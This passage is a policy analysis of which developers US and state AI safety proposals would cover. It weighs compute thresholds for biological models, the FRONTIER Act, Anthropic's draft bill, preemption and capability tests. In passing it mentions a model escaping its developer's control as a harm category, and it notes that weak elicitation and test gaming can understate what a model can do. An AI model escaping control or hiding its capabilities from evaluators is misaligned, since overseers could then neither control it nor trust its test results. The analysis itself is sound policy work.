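A model trained on a lot of biological data could still avoid the lower threshold if it was trained on even more data of other kinds. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included protein and genome databases but consisted mostly of other material, so the order probably didn't cover it.

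The gap could be much larger than that. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences with an average length of 200 amino acids, or 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. If a general model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, including all of these, they would make up only 14 percent of its data. If the training used less than 10^26 operations in total, the developer would not have had to report anything.

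A startup could get the same result by continuing to train an open-weight model. Suppose it takes DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trains it on another trillion tokens of protein sequences. Biological data would make up about 6 percent of the model's total training data. But the added training alone would take 2.2 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the biological threshold, and cost about $310,000.

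A company could also avoid the lower threshold cheaply by diluting its training data. If its run was slightly above 10^23 operations, it could add a little more ordinary text than it has biological data, so that biology was no longer the majority. This would roughly double the cost of the run, adding about $140,000.

Legislators could close most of the gap by counting the operations a developer uses to train on biological data, whatever else is in the training set. This would cover some developers of general models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would reach 10^23 such operations if biological sequences made up only about 3 percent of its pre-training data. Developers of general models would have to work out how much of their data was biological, which few have had a legal reason to do.

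### The models above 10^23

The table compares some well-known models with the order's biological threshold. The costs cover only the final training run, at an assumed $140 million per 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Estimated cost | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40B) | 2.2 × 10^24 | $3.1 million | Arc Institute, a nonprofit |
| EDEN (28B) | 1.95 × 10^24 | $2.7 million | Basecamp Research, a British startup |
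| ESM3 (98B) | About 10^24 | $1.4 million | EvolutionaryScale, an American startup |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | $840,000 | Tsinghua University and BioMap, a biotech company |
| ESM2-15B | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | $14,000 to $140,000 | Meta, a large company |
| ESM2-150M | 10^21 | $1,400 | Meta, a large company |

ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. Hayes and colleagues (2024) used it to design working fluorescent proteins very different from known ones. The founders of EvolutionaryScale, the startup that developed ESM3, came from Meta's research division, and its investors included NVIDIA and Amazon. In *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, NVIDIA claimed that the startup had used more compute to train ESM3 than anyone had used for a biological foundation model before. If so, the first American company to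 cross the order's biological threshold by a wide margin may well have been a startup.

The figure for EDEN comes from Basecamp Research, which says it trained the model on 1,008 NVIDIA processors. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the training run would take about eight weeks. Researchers from NVIDIA and Microsoft worked with the company, according to The Decoder, so a startup doesn't necessarily need a large technical staff of its own to train a model this big.

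The two Meta models are below the threshold. Big technology companies can easily afford larger runs, and Epoch AI points out that Meta and Google DeepMind regularly use ten or a hundred times as much compute on other kinds of models. In biology, they have often worked on models that need less. Epoch AI's later analysis separates protein language models like ESM3 from specialized models like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor. The leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the specialized models. A threshold that covers a startup's language model could therefore miss a specialized model from one of the world's richest companies.

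Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this. A threshold of 10^24 would exclude Tsinghua and BioMap but still cover the Arc Institute and Basecamp, and EvolutionaryScale would be borderline. A threshold of 10^25 would cover none of the models in the table. No threshold in between would cover only the large companies, because the largest training runs in the table weren't theirs.

Adding a revenue test like California's to a biological threshold would exempt startups, but it would also exempt almost everyone else. With a $500 million minimum, the heavier duties would probably not cover any of the four models above 10^23.

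The affiliate rule could make Biohub an exception. Biohub, a nonprofit research organization founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has since bought EvolutionaryScale, as Latent Space's *ESM* reports. If a court decided that Zuckerberg controls both Biohub and Meta, Meta's revenue would count toward Biohub's under California's definition, and the heavier duties could then apply to Biohub.

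### How small a covered developer could be

At the speed assumed earlier, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours. A company could rent 64 chips and finish in roughly 45 days. Five people with a modest seed investment could do that, as could a university laboratory with a decent grant.

Some developers wouldn't have to rent chips. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute trained GenomeOcean, a DNA model with 4 billion parameters, on a government supercomputer using publicly funded computing time. A model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Compute cost is therefore a poor guide to a developer's wealth in this field, even though one of the main reasons for using compute thresholds was that cost would indicate wealth.

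The moat argument is much stronger here than it was for general models. Commerce's estimate of the reporting burden, which Rinehart converted to about $33,000 a company each year, comes to almost a quarter of the cost of a 10^23 run. Fuller duties would be worse. The Future Society estimated €0.82 million in compliance costs for a model trained with 10^24 operations under the draft EU Act. Most of that cost doesn't fall with compute, so a developer at 10^23 might spend about six times as much on compliance as on its final training run. (Both estimates concern general models, and a law on biological models could ask for less.)

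These developers would also start with fewer safeguards than a company like Anthropic. Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards, such as filtered training data, risk evaluations or access controls. The most capable models, including ESM3, tended to have more. The general lack of safeguards is a good reason to want some duties in this field, but it also means nearly every covered developer would have to build its safety work from nothing.

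Some of the order's reporting duties would make little sense for developers of biological models. Companies had to report who possessed a model's weights and how the weights were protected. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of biological sequence models were free to download, so most developers would have to report that their weights were unprotected and available to anyone.

A fixed threshold would also cover more developers over time. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 6-fold. A developer that now uses 10^22 operations and keeps up with the 3.7-fold rate would reach 10^23 in about 21 months. For specialized models, the rate is about 2.2-fold a year, so the same increase would take almost three years. Many developers might eventually be affected. A scientist at the Joint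 Genome Institute estimated that 500 to 800 genome foundation models were already available, although one group can release several.

Legislators could narrow the scope by exempting academic research, as New York's act does for accredited colleges and universities in the state. That would cover American universities doing work like Tsinghua's, but not a startup with the same model. Whether it would cover a nonprofit like the Arc Institute would depend on the wording.

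### Whether compute predicts danger in biology

The burden on small developers would be easier to justify if more compute reliably meant more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general models, are unsure that they make sense in biology. A threshold needs a strong relationship between compute and risk, and they found little research on scaling laws for specialized biological tools. They think training data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. Heim and Koessler are more open to thresholds for large sequence models like ESM3, but say the evidence for those is also limited.

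An experiment illustrates the difficulty. *dnaHNet* (2026) trained DNA models of three designs at several levels of compute, then measured how well each model's predictions about protein mutations matched laboratory results. A score of 0 means the two rankings were unrelated, and 1 means they were identical.

| Design | Score with the least compute | Score with the most compute |
|---|---|---|
| dnaHNet | 0.260 (8 × 10^18) | 0.327 (6.4 × 10^19) |
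| StripedHyena2 | 0.264 (10^19) | 0.311 (7.1 × 10^19) |
| Transformer | 0.135 (8 × 10^18) | 0.156 (8 × 10^19) |

Within each design, models trained with more compute scored better. But the smallest dnaHNet model easily beat the largest transformer while using a tenth of the compute. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered the transformer but not the better-scoring dnaHNet model.

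These runs used less than a thousandth of 10^23 operations, and the ranking may not hold for bigger models. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes the methods behind EDEN, found that a transformer design gained more from scale than competing designs. The two results come from different data and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that nobody can judge a biological model's ability from its compute without knowing its design.

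A compute threshold would also exempt most small models trained for one task, even if one of them was the best available tool for a worrying task. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) notes that these small models often outperform large genomic models and are faster and cheaper to train.

Protein models provide the best support for using compute as a first filter. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the models' internal information about protein structure improves predictably with training compute, so compute could work reasonably well as a filter for a family of similar models. But repeating the same protein data gives diminishing returns, so even within a family the relationship depends on how much new data the developer can find.

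All of this evidence concerns scientific usefulness, such as predicting a protein's structure well. That is very different from making a weapon, which none of these results measures. Compute seems to be a weaker guide to ability in biological models than in chatbots, and its relationship with danger in biology seems almost unknown.

### Sorting by training data or function

Training data looks like a promising alternative, because a developer knows what is in its data before training starts. A law could, for example, cover only models trained on sequences from dangerous viruses. A company working on plant enzymes would then have no duties, however much compute it used.

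The standard datasets, however, mix viral sequences with all the others. According to Epoch AI, about 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses are known pathogens. UniRef, the collection developers use most often, draws on the same database. A rule that covered any model with viral training data could therefore include a large share of the field, down to models that cost $1,400 to train. To narrow it, legislators would need a short list of sequences of concern or a minimum amount of such data. Developers could then leave those sequences out to avoid the duties. That might be a good outcome, but it would hinder companies that develop vaccines.

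*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) instead proposes sorting models into risk tiers based on their potential for misuse, how accessible they are and how serious the consequences could be. It rates data analysis and library screening as low risks. It rates protein design as a moderate risk, with more concern when the user can also get the designs made. The tiers are a rough guide for policymakers, not a validated scoring system.

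This scheme would place a startup that designs new proteins in a higher tier than one that uses AI to sort through existing drug candidates, even if the protein designer spent only a few thousand dollars training its model and the other startup had a large computing budget. Many AI biotech startups mainly design proteins, so duties that began at the moderate tier could reach more small firms than the 10^23 threshold would.

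## Would the federal proposals of 2026 bring startups in?

The federal proposals of 2026 would probably not bring in ordinary startups. The two most detailed proposals combine training compute with spending or revenue, and the companies they would newly subject to the heavier duties are rich laboratories that sell little. The possible exception is a draft bill by Anthropic, which David Sacks says will eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His claim depends on whether the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's policy framework, which it probably does. Congress doesn't seem to have passed any of these proposals as of early December 2026.

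### The coverage tests

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026. A month later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The table compares both proposals with California's test for its heavier duties.

| Proposal or law | Training compute | Money | Period |
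|---|---|---|---|
| California, heavier duties | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research and development | One year |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 | No test | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months |
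| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue, and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act's large tier is easier to enter than it looks because its revenue and spending tests cover 36 months. A company reaches it by averaging about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. Anthropic's spending test is three times as high, but a company can meet it without any revenue.

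The FRONTIER Act would also apply its test on the first day of every month. A laboratory that began spending $125 million a month on AI would reach $1 billion after eight months. It would have at least 90 days after entering the large tier to publish a safety framework. It could then stay in the tier long after cutting its budget, because its earlier spending would count toward the total for three years.

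Like California's act, the FRONTIER Act adds the finances of affiliates to those of the developer. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company that controls a laboratory directly might not count. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but if it stays in the act, a big company could keep a laboratory in a lower tier by owning it directly.

### Four firms

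The next table applies the tests to four imaginary firms. Each firm's yearly revenue and AI spending have stayed constant for three years. The first three earn all their revenue from AI, while the fourth, a bank, earns almost none from it.

| Firm | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | California | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $100 million | None | None | None |
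| Lean laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $250 million | Light duties | None | Lowest tier |
| Rich laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Light duties | All duties | Large tier |
| Bank | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $250 million | All duties | None | Lowest tier |

The startup would have no duties under any of the three federal proposals, though the EU would impose its full set of duties. A biotech startup with a DNA model the size of Evo 2 would be even further from being covered.

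Both federal proposals would give the heavier duties to the rich laboratory, the firm that California's revenue test handles worst. The FRONTIER Act would do so only because the laboratory has some sales. If it had none, it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. That could matter for a company like SSI, worth $32 billion according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, if it trained a large enough model before it had much to sell.

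Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold but isn't broader in every case. The lean laboratory and the bank exceed that threshold twentyfold but have no duties under the framework, because neither earns or spends enough on AI.

Anthropic's framework could already cover Reflection AI, the startup that agreed to pay $150 million a month for computing. That contract comes to $1.8 billion a year, so Reflection would meet the framework's spending test if it used more than about 56 percent of the computing for research and development. Its first model, Beam, probably took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, slightly above the framework's compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover Reflection until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Reflection is a startup by age, but it wouldn't struggle to pay for some biology tests.

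### The case for counting spending

An entity trigger is a coverage test based on the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest argument for one. They point out that a powerful AI system now often combines several models with other software, and that its abilities also depend on how much computing power is used to run it. A rule based only on how one model was trained can therefore misclassify the system people use. American law already regulates companies instead of individual products in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly.

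Research spending is a sensible way to identify such companies. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably build a very capable system, whether it spends the money on one huge training run or many smaller improvements. It can also afford to comply, since biological safety work costing $5 million a year would take 0.5 percent of its research budget.

Counting all spending on AI research also addresses Appenzeller and Perault's objection to tests based on training cost, because the total includes work done before the final run. The FRONTIER Act counts this spending however a company records it, which makes the test harder to avoid through bookkeeping. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers still has to judge how to divide their cost between the two.

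An entity trigger can also cover big companies' small models, which the state laws leave out. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered company would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders. The report would therefore cover a small model distilled from the company's flagship, even if training it took only 10^24 operations. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but its safety frameworks have to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

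Spending tests can miss a small firm that releases a capable model. At the cautious rate of improvement used earlier, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would cost about $16 million to train two years later. That is 1.6 percent of Anthropic's spending threshold, so a startup could pay for the whole training run and still spend far too little to trigger the duties.

Something other than entity-based regulation has to deal with small developers. This is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, because they don't claim that entity-based regulation should be the only kind. Anthropic's framework allows for a later capability threshold, and its second part recommends public investment in defences that would make a biological attack harder "wherever the capability originates". Those defences would help against misuse of a startup's model as well as a large company's, but they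 take years to build.

### Fines for the lowest tier

The FRONTIER Act gives small frontier developers duties much like California's light ones, but with fines. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. (An earlier draft by the same sponsors allowed 15 days, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.)

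As in California, a company in the lowest tier could apparently comply without publishing anything about biology. The report covers only risk assessments done under a safety framework, and a company in that tier doesn't need a framework.

However, the FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If the lean laboratory published a report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million, three-quarters of its yearly revenue. It would face no fine under the main penalty clauses of the three state acts. A court might well impose much less than the maximum, but the daily penalty is the clearest way the bill would be harsher than state law on a company with little revenue.

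### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years, taking into account cheaper hardware and better training methods.

This protects startups well, since no official could bring them in by lowering a threshold. But it conflicts with the bill's instruction to set the thresholds so that they include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. At the central rate used earlier, better training methods would cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability from 10^26 operations to 10^25 before the first two-year review was due. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to match, so covering models with that capability at 10^25 operations would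 take another act of Congress.

An emergency order could still affect a startup below the threshold. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Unless the order provides otherwise, the suspension also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained "in substantial part" on the original model's outputs. This brings back part of the idea behind the distillation clause that New York deleted.

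It is less clear whether an order would bind an independent startup. The bill applies orders to the frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert or participation" with them. A startup that had downloaded open weights months earlier could argue that it was acting alone. If it lost, it could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. But the bill allows orders only when the original model is a frontier model, so an order could not cover a dangerous model that a startup trained from scratch with 10^25 operations.

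### What Sacks says about Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Sacks replied the next day in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations.

If the draft uses compute alone, it would cover all four firms in the table above. The price of a 10^25 training run, about $14 million today, would fall to about $1.4 million in four and a half years if chips kept improving at the rate assumed earlier. A startup with a modest first investment could then cross the threshold. But it would still be an exaggeration to say the draft would cover "most of Silicon Valley", because most startups there use other companies' models. Only about a dozen developers had crossed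 the threshold in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count.

If the draft keeps the framework's other condition, Sacks's claim is wrong for nearly every startup. The draft would then cover a company with less than $500 million in AI revenue only if the company spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, enough for about 70 training runs at the 10^25 threshold.

The evidence that the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending condition is fairly good but indirect. Baker Botts says the bill "materializes" the framework's ideas, but it attributes the revenue and spending figures to the framework, not the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into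 legislative language" in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Alex Bores, a critic of the draft who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also said that it closely matches the framework.

None of these statements quotes the draft's coverage clause. The quoted part of Sacks's post doesn't mention a revenue or spending test, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic removed one.

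Cheaper training could eventually bring more startups over a fixed 10^25 threshold, but small startups still wouldn't be covered while the revenue and spending test remained. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, said the draft gives the government almost no power to make rules. If that includes no power to adjust the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to raise them. Anthropic's framework recommended reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year, and it adjusts the $500 million figure for inflation.

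### Critics who want a stronger bill

AI safety advocates made the opposite complaint, that the draft is too weak. thezvi collected many of their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan, whose argument for entity triggers helps explain the framework's approach, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

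One objection to the draft concerns the power to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government couldn't use this power against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

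The critics also worry about the evaluators, whom a company could choose and pay as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, so Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies in the very large tier must hire evaluators with a government licence.

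Anthropic may have had an honest reason to limit the government's power. The federal government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June, and Bullock accepts that even someone who takes safety seriously might not trust the executive branch with a flexible power to shut down models. The limits also suit Anthropic's business, and several critics concluded that commercial interest was the real motive.

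These objections are mostly about what the government could do to large developers, while Sacks's is about which developers the bill would cover. Legislators could therefore answer both by giving the government stronger powers and keeping the revenue and spending test, since stricter evaluators would not affect a startup that never had to hire one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill's wording on state laws. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. None of his four points covers the compute threshold. No revised draft seems to have appeared by early December, and Baker Botts was still describing an early, private draft on November 5.

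### The Senate's unpublished bill

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another bill, which may address biological weapons more directly than the others. Cruz described it as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor.

We can't yet tell whether this bill would cover startups, because the senators haven't published the text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", which would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The words "AI Giants" in the headline suggest the duty is meant for large companies. But if the final text sets no minimum size, the duty could cover more companies than any compute threshold would, since even a startup with a tiny model could be asked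 whether it took reasonable steps.

The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Democrats won control of both chambers from January. Late that month, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*), which suggests he no longer expected a law in 2026. Crowell & Moring (2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain because Trump can still veto legislation.

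### What preemption would do to the state thresholds

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Trump has asked Congress for it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both include preemption, and the Senate proposal also included it at the time of Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). According to Cimino, some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for a safety bill without it.

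The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering independent audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors evidently want to replace those laws' main duties, although the word "new" might seem to spare acts already in force.

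The $500 million state revenue test would then matter much less. The rich laboratory would have to write a framework and pay for a yearly audit. The bank has the heavier duties under state law, but it would be in the lowest federal tier because it spends only $750 million on AI over three years. The startup would still have no duties.

The bigger effect would be on developers below 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's duties don't apply below that threshold, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. California could no longer respond to cheaper training by requiring developers above 10^25 to publish biological risk assessments, and New York couldn't restore its distillation clause as part of a disclosure law. A state might still be able to require safeguards against biological misuse directly, since that is not one of the three preempted areas. But such a rule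 would be hard to enforce without asking for test results or an audit.

Anthropic's framework would preempt state law more narrowly, only for specific functions such as testing "covered models" for catastrophic risk, and leave other powers with the states. A state could then write rules for smaller developers that the federal law did not cover. The leaked draft overrides state laws on largely the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act, and how much power the states keep may depend on the promised rewrite.

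Many safety groups want states to keep the power to make their own rules. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states add to it. States are also likely to keep legislating while Congress negotiates. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Democrats have won full control of six more states. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, the Act would block most new state duties of this kind, including any written for small developers with dangerous models.

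## Could tests of capability replace compute thresholds?

Capability tests could replace compute thresholds for deciding how much a developer must do about biological risk, but they are a poor way to decide which developers must test. If duties depend only on test results, every developer has to test its model to find out whether it has any duties, and a credible biological evaluation probably costs well over $100,000. A cheap filter, based on training compute or something else, would avoid most of that cost by picking out the models worth testing.

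### From a test score to a legal duty

Under a capability trigger, whether a law covers a model depends on what the model can do when tested. To write one, legislators have to decide who must test, which tests count, what result brings a model under the law, who checks that result and what duties follow. If a law applied the biological misuse duties to any model that scores at least 50 percent on a test of practical virology, each part of that rule could fail.

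Nobody knows which models exceed a capability threshold until someone tests them. Legislators can require every developer to test, or they can use another threshold to decide which developers must. The results also come only after training, so a duty about how developers handle training data, for example, can't sensibly depend on them.

Keeping tests secret makes them harder for outsiders to check. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta uses public tests, private tests of abilities with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests that are closest to actual misuse. Outsiders can repeat a public test, but its questions may end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that an outside firm reviewing the model excluded questions that appeared word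 for word in one public set. Private questions are less likely to leak, but a startup may not have access to them before a regulator uses them.

Capability tests also become outdated. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), most of the models exceeded the threshold for knowledge of biology with both harmless and harmful uses, and the paper warns that such thresholds can become obsolete within months. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on two of SecureBio's tests, so a trigger set at expert level on either test would cover all of them and wouldn't help decide which deserve attention first. *BioTIER* (2026) adds that existing biosecurity tests are often small or narrow, and that most don't separate knowledge useful for a catastrophe from ordinary research with some potential for misuse.

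A low score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, which is called weak elicitation. Nova Premier refused 17 percent of its 120 prompts and partly deflected another 18 percent, so on about 42 prompts the reviewers learned more about the model's willingness to answer than its ability. Trivial errors can also lower scores. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection corrected this for every model. A developer has less reason to look for such errors if a low score would exempt it from the law.

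Even a well-run test gives a noisy result. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 50 percent, and a regulator draws 100 fresh questions for each test. A model that would get 55 percent right over thousands of questions has about a 13 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent on one test. Lowering the trigger to 45 percent reduces the chance of missing that model to under 2 percent, but also covers weaker models that the law wasn't meant to reach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety margin of this kind.

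A high test score doesn't show that a model would help anyone in a laboratory. The trial with 153 novices found little clear benefit from models that did very well on written tests. Capability is therefore still a proxy for risk, though a closer one than compute. Legislators could use risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of an attack. But Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range, which is hard to turn into a legal threshold.

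Finally, a model's capabilities can change after it is tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes general-purpose models whose developers had left dangerous viral sequences out of the training data. Other people later fine-tuned the models on those sequences for beneficial purposes. A test of the original model would be weak evidence of what the new versions can do. A developer can prepare for this by fine-tuning its own model for biology before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but that adds to the cost.

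### How OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models

The largest companies have used capability triggers voluntarily for several years. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that in each policy it studied, the company names a dangerous capability, tests whether its models are approaching it, and strengthens security and safeguards when they do.

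OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of capability, and neither definition includes a score. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), "High" covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" covers those that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025 because the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" (Semafor, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025). OpenAI was acting on a possibility and hadn't shown that novices succeeded more often with the model. It has given GPT-5.5 the same classification.

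Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds.

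Precaution also influenced Anthropic's decisions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* attributes Claude Opus 4's stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, to both greater biological capability and precautionary principles. *BioTIER* describes the safeguards on the later Opus 4.8 as a response to evidence that the model "could plausibly" help people with basic training, and reports that it didn't cross CB-2. Google DeepMind went further, adding precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it placed both below its critical level for these weapons.

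Anthropic tried specifying its tests in advance but abandoned this approach in October 2024, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one. The replacement was a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the capability threshold. Anthropic also dropped a rule to spend 1 percent of compute on eliciting models' capabilities. The current policy doesn't specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement.

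This flexibility is sensible inside a company but would cause problems in a statute. A developer can check whether it used more than 10^26 operations, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Someone would have to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI only 25 percent for outside validation of its risk models, because OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approves them. An independent official could decide instead of the developer, but a startup would then find the decision harder to predict.

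Precaution is also much harder on some firms than others. When OpenAI treats a model as High without proof, it can add filters on its own servers and keep selling access. A startup that releases open weights can't enforce filters on other people's computers, so the same precaution might mean not releasing the model at all.

The result of a capability test also depends on its baseline. Anthropic suggests judging CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the standard doesn't change when competitors improve. Reflection's "Limited" rating compares Beam with other current open-weight models. If a law used Reflection's baseline, a startup whose model matched an already dangerous one would have no duties.

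### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four quantities that a threshold could measure. It recommends starting with the law's purpose, then considering when each quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

| Basis | Example | When a developer knows | The report's view |
|---|---|---|---|
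| Developer | Number of employees | Usually before training | Generally undesirable if it ignores how AI companies differ |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Not to be used alone; best as a cheap first filter |
| Risk evaluation | Score on a test of a dangerous ability | After training | Promising, but with practical problems |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Promising, but with practical problems |

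The report argues against using ordinary measures of company size because small firms, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. Such measures can also cover a huge company that works in another industry and is only experimenting with AI, as California's revenue test does with the bank described earlier.

The number of users is a poor basis for biological misuse duties, since one capable user could be enough to cause harm. The users of an open-weight model are also hard to count.

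The report suggests exempting firms by revenue or staff if the law's aim is to encourage startups, and using evaluation results if the aim is to discourage misuse of a dangerous capability. SB 53 has both aims, and no single threshold can serve both, because a small firm with a dangerous model should be exempt under the first and covered under the second.

Capability tests are easier to verify than training compute. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model, while checking training compute may require monitoring the computers a developer uses. But someone outside the company has to do the checking. The report cites an earlier New York AI law to warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

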